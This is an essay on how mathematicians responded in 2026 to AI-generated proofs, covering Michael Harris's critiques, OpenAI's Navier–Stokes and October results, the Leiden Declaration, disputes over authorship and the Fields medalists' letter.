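Harris has less evidence about the military. In Boston Review, he argues that since the war against Iran it has become harder to distinguish AI companies from arms suppliers, which is awkward for mathematicians who like the technology but refuse to work on weapons. In August he went further and wrote in Silicon Reckoner that he was "thoroughly convinced" that formalized mathematics would accompany the development of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

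Computer scientists invented the forerunners of Lean to verify software and hardware, and drones need reliable software as much as pacemakers do. Harris accepts that formalization is important for software but objects to it in mathematical research. He thought of stipulating that nobody may formalize his future articles.

Hales told Harris this would be irresponsible, because it could eventually license industry to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash. Hales later explained that he had been thinking of disastrous software bugs. Harris found the danger "exceedingly remote". Harris's own prediction seems similarly remote, since a formalized theorem in the Langlands program is a long way from a working drone.

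### Technology as a force of nature

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Harris was frustrated that speakers treated AI as a natural phenomenon. He wanted them to describe it as the result of decisions by "a tiny caste" of rich and powerful people.

He had made this charge in most detail in December 2024, in Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*. In "Machine-Assisted Proof", an article for the American Mathematical Society, Tao saw no reason why computers could not take over certain long calculations "as technology advances". Harris objected that Tao wrote as if the technology were "a self-driving tank or bulldozer" and left out the executives, investors and government contracts that determine which technology advances.

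Harris also disliked Tao's term "project manager". Tao imagined large collaborations in which managers would break a proof into pieces for other people, who might not understand the whole, to work on. He hoped this would let people without advanced training contribute to research. Harris thought the history of automation suggested a less cheerful outcome. He recalled Gaspard de Prony, who organized many human calculators to produce tables of logarithms and marveled that the least intelligent made the fewest errors.

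The point about managers is good, but Harris reads too much into "as technology advances". An engineer can say that a tunnel under a river is feasible without saying that anyone must dig it. Tao also knows who controls the technology. In a London lecture, he said that private industry has "orders of magnitude more resources" and that academics cannot compete to develop the biggest models. He called for research into lightweight models that would fit on a lab computer, and suggested public funding for it. Harris quotes all of this, but he was disappointed that Tao didn't ask how society might be organized so that academics could compete.

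Public funding alone would not satisfy Harris. The National Science Foundation pays for the institute at Carnegie Mellon, which aims to "empower mathematicians to take advantage of new technologies for mathematical reasoning". Harris lists it among the influences that encourage AI's enthusiasts. He prefers small projects that avoid commercial products, such as one that used a hundred-line machine learning program written on a laptop. Another received Swiss public funds and included the Fields medalist Maryna Viazovska among its authors. Such projects show that mathematicians can use AI on their own terms, though none could do what OpenAI did in September.

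Harris has better evidence for his charge in *News, rumors, gossip*, which discusses a meeting that OpenAI held for mathematicians in August 2026. Daniel Litt, who spoke there, wrote that the participants took it as a starting point, "rather than subject to debate", that AI will become robustly superhuman at mathematics. Litt called his own talk "The End of Mathematics" but said this was not a prediction. Accepting a premise for the sake of discussion can be useful, and this one may well be true, but accepting it also allowed the guests to skip the questions Harris wanted them to ask, which were where the superhuman machine will be built, who will build and operate it, how they will power it, and why.

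### In defense of the Luddites

Buzzard's remark on Harris's blog, "I think you're being a luddite!", prompted Harris to defend the original Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. In Silicon Reckoner, he draws on the historian E. P. Thompson's account, in which they were defending rights that custom and law had given them, with wide public support, as part of a long struggle by workers to control their own livelihoods. He contrasts this with the familiar story that they were deluded men who thought they could stop progress by smashing looms.

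Harris thinks the familiar version appeals to people who believe in technological determinism, which he says has two meanings. Some historians use the term for the thesis that technology is the main force driving history. It can also mean that technology develops by itself, like a species evolving, while people help it along more or less unwittingly. Someone can believe the first without the second. For example, the printing press may have changed Europe more than any king did, but printers still decided what to print. Harris objects mainly to the second meaning, because it makes resistance look pointless.

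He had met this attitude at a discussion of AI at the New York Psychoanalytic Institute. Harris asked why a handful of corporations should make decisions with such serious consequences, and whether the process should be subject to democratic oversight. A historian on the panel replied that Gandhi's promotion of hand weaving during India's struggle for independence had been noble but futile. Harris wondered why one defeat should mean that resistance would fail again, and says *Silicon Reckoner* came out of five years of thinking about it.

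Harris is right that the weavers' defeat proves nothing about mathematicians, but the comparison doesn't show that the weavers should have won, either. His essay opens with the economist Joel Mokyr's observation that almost any new technology makes some people better off and others worse off. Cheap cloth hurt weavers and helped people who needed shirts. Similarly, a machine proof may hurt the mathematician who wanted to find it and help a colleague who needs the theorem. Those who gain deserve a say as well as those who lose.

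### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

Mathematicians had considered the Navier–Stokes problem important long before 2026, but OpenAI decided when to attack it, for reasons that had little to do with fluids. According to OpenAI, its staff heard rumors on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumors and the performance of a new internal model inspired them to set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

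People kept steering the work after that:

1. They gave groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, so that some groups looked for a proof that fluids always flow smoothly and others for a counterexample.
2. They also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).
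3. They then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
4. They used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. It found a swirl of fluid that spirals inward and stretches long and thin until its speed grows without bound. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as the official problem statement allows. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

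The rumor turned out to be about Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had found a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, but had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair found it first. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

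OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release and accessed no specific user data. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) also quotes a denial that Buckmaster's prompts influenced the system. But OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios said the controversy raised the question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work. Mathematicians who decide they can't may have to work without some of the best tools available.

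This fits Harris's account of who sets the agenda fairly well. OpenAI set its timetable in response to a rumor that somebody else had succeeded, then concentrated on the problem its model seemed most likely to solve. It was less secretive than Harris might have expected, since it published the proof, the Lean code and a description of how people had guided the agents, though it did not release the model.

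OpenAI's statements that month also show both sides of the argument about determinism. On 21 September, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians, and that it was discussing how to inform the community so as to "prepare and adapt the field". Harris complains about this kind of language, in which progress arrives and mathematicians adjust. Yet OpenAI had ended its Navier–Stokes announcement by saying that its goals "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress", which implies that the company can choose the pace and that it is not inevitable.

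### The October papers

The October collection contained 722 papers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. When people contribute only one prompt, much of their work is choosing the problem, and OpenAI chose the problems for this collection.

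OpenAI disclosed less about each result than it had about Navier–Stokes. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. By their count, the collection apparently solved 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models had drawn up that ranking of which problems matter most.

Some of the papers depend on others in the collection. One concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and uses two other new results from the collection. A mathematician who wants to understand it therefore has to read more of OpenAI's papers first.

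The release immediately affected people already working on these problems. According to Tsingos (2026), in *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI*, the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamented that the machine had solved every problem he was working on. Nobody had told him what to study, but he now had to find something else or study the machine's solutions. Twenty-five Fields medalists had already protested in September about companies using open problems to test their models.

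Other mathematicians disagree about how far AI should go. For *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*, Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen members of Harvard's mathematics department. Some worried that AI proofs lack proper citations and explanations. Melanie Matchett Wood, a professor there, wanted mathematicians to use AI to increase human understanding without letting the knowledge be stored only in machines.

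OpenAI said in October that it would fund workshops, conferences and special programs to help people understand major results produced by AI. It had already announced free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. Harris could hardly object to mathematicians meeting to understand a proof, but the money would also draw their attention to the questions that OpenAI's model happened to answer. Mathematicians can refuse the money, though that will be harder for a young mathematician whose department has just lost its own funding.

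## Who should decide, and have mathematicians begun to?

A mathematician who dislikes the companies' influence can turn down their work and money, but one person's refusal changes little. So Harris has also tried to get the profession to act together. The main result is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which he wrote with Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and thirteen others.

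The idea came out of a workshop on mechanization at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. About sixty people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and philosophers. Breman (2025) reports in *Workshop “Mechanization and mathematical research”* that Emily Riehl ended her talk by asking how automated formalization would affect human understanding, which she called "the real point of what we do". The organizers returned to the subject in March in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), and two of them also helped to draft the Declaration.

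Drafting took eight months. Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner (2026) that the authors, whose relations to AI were "extremely varied", had discussed the scope of the text at length. Alper, for example, has a second affiliation with Google DeepMind, while Harris thinks formalizing mathematical research is almost always a waste of time. The sixteen authors wrote that mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI, which is the opposite of the determinism Harris complains about. They did not ask for a ban.

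### What the Declaration asks for

The authors list five values and five threats, which match up roughly like this:

| What the authors value | What they think threatens it |
|---|---|
| Proofs that give certainty and explain why a result is true | Plausible but wrong arguments that overload reviewers |
| Results with named authors, who take credit and responsibility | Models that reuse published work without citing it |
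| Arguments that people can check without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Rewards for using AI, which put people without access at a disadvantage |
| Shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Press releases that publicize results before mathematicians can evaluate them |
| Communities that have expert judgment and choose their own questions and methods | Technology companies' growing part in those choices |

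The last row is about autonomy, which mathematicians can lose without anyone giving them orders. Suppose a young researcher can work on a question that an AI tool will probably settle in a month, or on one that may take five years and lead to a new theory. If hiring committees count solved problems, the researcher has a good reason to choose the quick question. A company's offer of free computing adds to that reason, and a department that is short of money can't bargain very hard over the terms. The authors warn that questions may get priority because they suit machines, regardless of how significant experts think they are, and that mathematicians may permanently lose some of their understanding of the field.

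Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, is less worried about this because he thinks mathematicians have a lot of power. If a company produced results they found dull, he doubts its money could change their minds. They would point out that its system does X but not Y, and the company would feel challenged to do Y. He is probably right about established mathematicians' taste. But in his example the company still decides whether to do Y. Money can also affect which young mathematicians get jobs, and so whose taste counts in twenty years.

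Most of the recommendations for individuals concern good conduct, such as disclosing the use of AI and checking citations. A few others would change who controls the technology:

- Mathematical organizations should support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are independent of industry in their money and their management.
- Governments should pay for public computing, so that researchers have an alternative to the companies' products.
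- Funders should consider the Declaration's values when they evaluate joint projects between academics and companies.
- Mathematical organizations should give researchers who work with companies access to lawyers, and help to develop codes of practice.

Legal help would be the easiest to start. A lawyer could advise a mathematician who receives an offer like Handshake AI's to ask who the client is. Public laboratories would be harder. Running a model can be cheap, but somebody has to train it first, and the authors give no budget. They suggest using smaller systems where possible, and say that preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

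They acknowledge that mathematicians have recognized standing in academic and public policy but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their discipline. The Declaration also contains no deadlines or penalties.

### Harris's version and the joint version

Harris's own views are sharper than the joint text he signed. Nine days after its release, Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. The joint text is more permissive and mentions many reasons for doing research, from curiosity to practical problems. It also advises authors to provide formal proofs where feasible, to make reviewing easier, whereas Harris calls the formalization of research "stultifying". The joint text does not mention the gift economy or unalienated labor.

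People can sign the Declaration without accepting Harris's politics. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reported that the Declaration had more than 130 signatories at its release, and by late November it had 4,445. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, as did the Mathlib Initiative, named after Lean's library, and the Carnegie Mellon institute that Harris had listed among the influences encouraging AI's enthusiasts. The institute called the recommendations "intentionally modest", which helps explain why so many people could agree to them.

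Few of the signatories worked for AI companies. Harris found in Silicon Reckoner that by 31 July nobody had signed as affiliated with Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind appeared only as Alper's second affiliation. The startup Axiom Math had several signatories and Harmonic had one. Harris concluded that the technology industry is hostile to the Declaration. That may be true, but employees could also agree with the Declaration and prefer not to criticize their employer publicly. The Declaration asks companies to let mathematicians speak openly about corporate policy, evidently with such pressure in mind.

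Some critics think the Declaration defends arrangements that were already failing. Gowers dislikes the present journal system and cannot support the demand that results keep appearing in peer-reviewed venues. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, argues that companies announce results in blog posts because mathematics' channels can't accommodate AI-generated work. Although this explains why a company might post a proof on its own website, it doesn't explain why the company would advertise the proof before outsiders had read it.

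### Can a machine be an author?

The most contested recommendation is to "affirm the humanity of authorship", which means giving credit and responsibility to people and never to automated systems. Gowers imagines an AI that reads the literature, finds problems, solves them and formalizes the solutions, leaving nothing for a human to take credit or responsibility for. He and Hales think this has in effect already happened with the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Geordie Williamson signed the Leiden Declaration but commented on its website that it is "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors.

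OpenAI took a similar position when it released its ten results in the summer. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes OpenAI's statement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent what the system did. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but credited the model with the mathematical arguments. One of the Declaration's authors complained to Harris that it was "extremely political" of them to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. Crediting the model was also good for business, since people who admire it may want to buy access.

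Harris replies that logic cannot settle who counts as an author, because authorship is a social convention. He takes examples from the historian Peter Galison's work on particle physics, where experiments became so large that the participants had to write rules for authorship. In 1988 the collaboration behind a detector at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors on every physics paper, and its engineers as well on the first. In 1994 another collaboration, at Fermilab, required twelve hours of work a week for authorship, a number that does not follow from the concept of an author.

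Harris also argues that only something that intends to be an author can be one. If a huge pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he says, the pile would not be its author. That seems right, but the blocks fell at random, whereas OpenAI's agents tried many approaches to a problem and built on the ones that worked. People can also be authors without intending to be. If a mathematician scribbles a proof on a napkin to settle a bet and then throws it away, whoever finds the napkin should still put her name on the proof. Harris says his analysis is beside the point, because people will settle the question politically.

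Journals could resolve much of the dispute by recording separately who found an argument and who is responsible for it. OpenAI is right that a paper should not credit a person with finding a proof that a model found, and Harris is right that a model cannot be held responsible for one. He points out that courts spent decades assigning responsibility for the gas leak at Bhopal, and nobody suggested blaming the tank. A journal could name the people who vouch for a proof and state beside their names that a model found it. This would not be a large change, since the Declaration already asks authors to disclose their tools.

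Existing authorship rules do not handle AI-produced papers well. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. Harris concludes that OpenAI will have to name human authors if it wants to publish in those journals. But if a model did all the intellectual work, no human would qualify as an author under a strict reading of the rule, and the ACM could not publish the paper.

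Another question is whom to reward. Gowers imagines that Person A gets a model to solve an important problem with one prompt, and Person B works out what the solution means and explains it to others. He would give Person B most of the credit, much as readers are grateful to whoever writes a beautiful textbook. He also suspects that people will eventually stop associating theorems with mathematicians, and that this may be no worse than leaving most stars without names.

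Mathematicians may lose credit even if companies cite carefully. Bachman observes in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians usually cite only the results they use directly. If a person proves A, a machine uses A to prove B, and another machine uses B to prove C, the paper on C need not mention the person. People have always lost credit this way, but they would lose it much faster if machines built new results on earlier ones every day.

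### Papers that nobody may formalize

Harris has also considered forbidding the formalization of his future papers, to show that human decisions about the future of mathematics are "at least conceivable". He did not expect to be able to enforce the ban, and compared his power to do so to that of the Lenape, the people who lived where Philadelphia now stands, to enforce their treaty with William Penn.

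Harris would find it hard even to know when somebody had disobeyed. Gowers recently used Harmonic's Aristotle system to formalize a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean, and anyone with a copy of Harris's paper could formalize it the same way in private.

Hales's warning about collapsing bridges seems exaggerated for one number theorist's papers, but he has a better point about the example Harris sets. If many authors copied Harris, mathematicians who wanted to build on their theorems would lose a way of checking them. The ban also fits badly with Harris's gift economy, because people who give something away don't normally restrict how the recipient may examine it. If his real objection is to weapons and surveillance, a condition against those uses would address that objection more directly, though it would be no easier to enforce.

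### Should mathematicians decide alone?

Harris wants mathematicians to say what mathematics is for, but that doesn't mean they alone should decide. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist who helped organize the Leiden workshop, agrees with Harris that mechanical reasoning will change what mathematics is as well as how people do it. He thinks mathematicians must renegotiate this among themselves "and with society".

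Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts more weight on the profession. He argues that assigning value to mathematics is part of a mathematician's job, and that mathematicians should be comfortable moving the goalposts. If somebody invented alchemy at noon and gold had lost its value by dinner, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. Similarly, mathematicians can reasonably value a proof less once machines can produce proofs easily.

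Venkatesh and Braverman can both be right, because there is more than one thing to decide. Mathematicians can decide which theorems to admire, but other people have a claim to decide how much public money mathematicians receive and what companies may build. Similarly, doctors judge whether an operation went well, but they do not decide alone how much a country spends on hospitals.

Mathematicians therefore need reasons that persuade outsiders. Gowers rejects the most natural one, that finding a proof after years of struggle is deeply satisfying. He would be sad to lose that life, but he finds it hard to ask everyone to resist the easy way because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys the slow way. Braverman responds to the worry about money by saying that the American academic research community in mathematics has only about 8,000 people. He adds that a society in which machines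 do most of the thinking will need mathematically trained people to keep humans in charge. That need is a good reason to teach many people mathematics, but a weaker reason to fund research in, say, the Langlands program.

Gowers gives a reason that applies more directly to research. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the tradition would take decades. He fears that AI could have the same effect more gently, by removing people's motivation to spend years becoming experts. The public has an interest in avoiding this even if it doesn't care whether mathematicians enjoy their work.

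Harris wants both autonomy for mathematicians and democratic oversight of AI, but these demands are compatible only as long as voters want roughly the mathematics that mathematicians want. A parliament could vote to buy its theorems from OpenAI and close the mathematics departments. The Declaration has the same difficulty, because it defends researchers' freedom to shape their own field while calling on governments to regulate the industry that is reshaping it.

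### The medalists and the advisory group

The next collective statement came on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields medalists argued that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". Tao signed the letter, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). Within two weeks nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter.

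Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agreed with the medalists that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
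- Differences again: 12, 18, 24
- And again: 6, 6

Gowers found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row of *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it later in his education. The claim that understanding is the primary goal kept him from signing. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers thinks the field has benefited from having both, and did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. His objection also applies to Harris, who tends to treat understanding as the aim of the whole profession.

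Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thought the medalists' objections would "not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that standards of understanding have changed before. His examples include the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. But people wrote those pages, so somebody understood each part when it appeared, whereas mathematicians studying the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis have to start from parts that nobody understood.

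The letter gave its signatories no power over companies, but Martin Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's reaction to it was the original impetus for the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI approached some of the eventual members about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, who had refused to sign the letter, and Hairer, who had signed it.

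Hairer acknowledges that AI labs can ignore the group and that their publicity departments will try to spin whatever it recommends. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' behavior if they refused to say how to improve it. Jerome Buzzi, a reader of his post, wondered whether this was a good use of anyone's energy. Buzzi wrote that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to help them if they had been "interested in the slightest" in academic standards.

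The group then asked mathematicians how labs should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that labs stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. In case they carry on, it recommends that for proofs nobody yet understands they should:

1. search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently;
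2. rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper and formalize it as far as possible;
3. put the results in a repository that no AI lab controls;
4. publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
5. explain how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve;
6. help to pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

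OpenAI released its October collection a week later. It followed some of this advice by formalizing many of the proofs and promising money for workshops, but it disclosed the prompts behind very few of the results. The labs also did not stop testing advanced problems on private models, which produced the December results on invariant subspaces and four-dimensional spheres.

Mathematicians have much more power over their own institutions. In October, 32 of them from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends partnerships with industry "guided by the mathematics community", which would need the companies' agreement. It also recommends changing what universities reward, and mathematics departments could begin at their next hiring meeting by choosing someone like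 Gowers's Person B.

In December, three theoretical computer scientists were surveying colleagues about how FOCS, one of their field's two leading conferences, should change now that machines can prove theorems. The organizers could, for example, refuse any paper whose authors cannot explain the proof in person. OpenAI could ignore such a rule and post its results online, but a graduate student who needs a publication to get a job would have to obey it.
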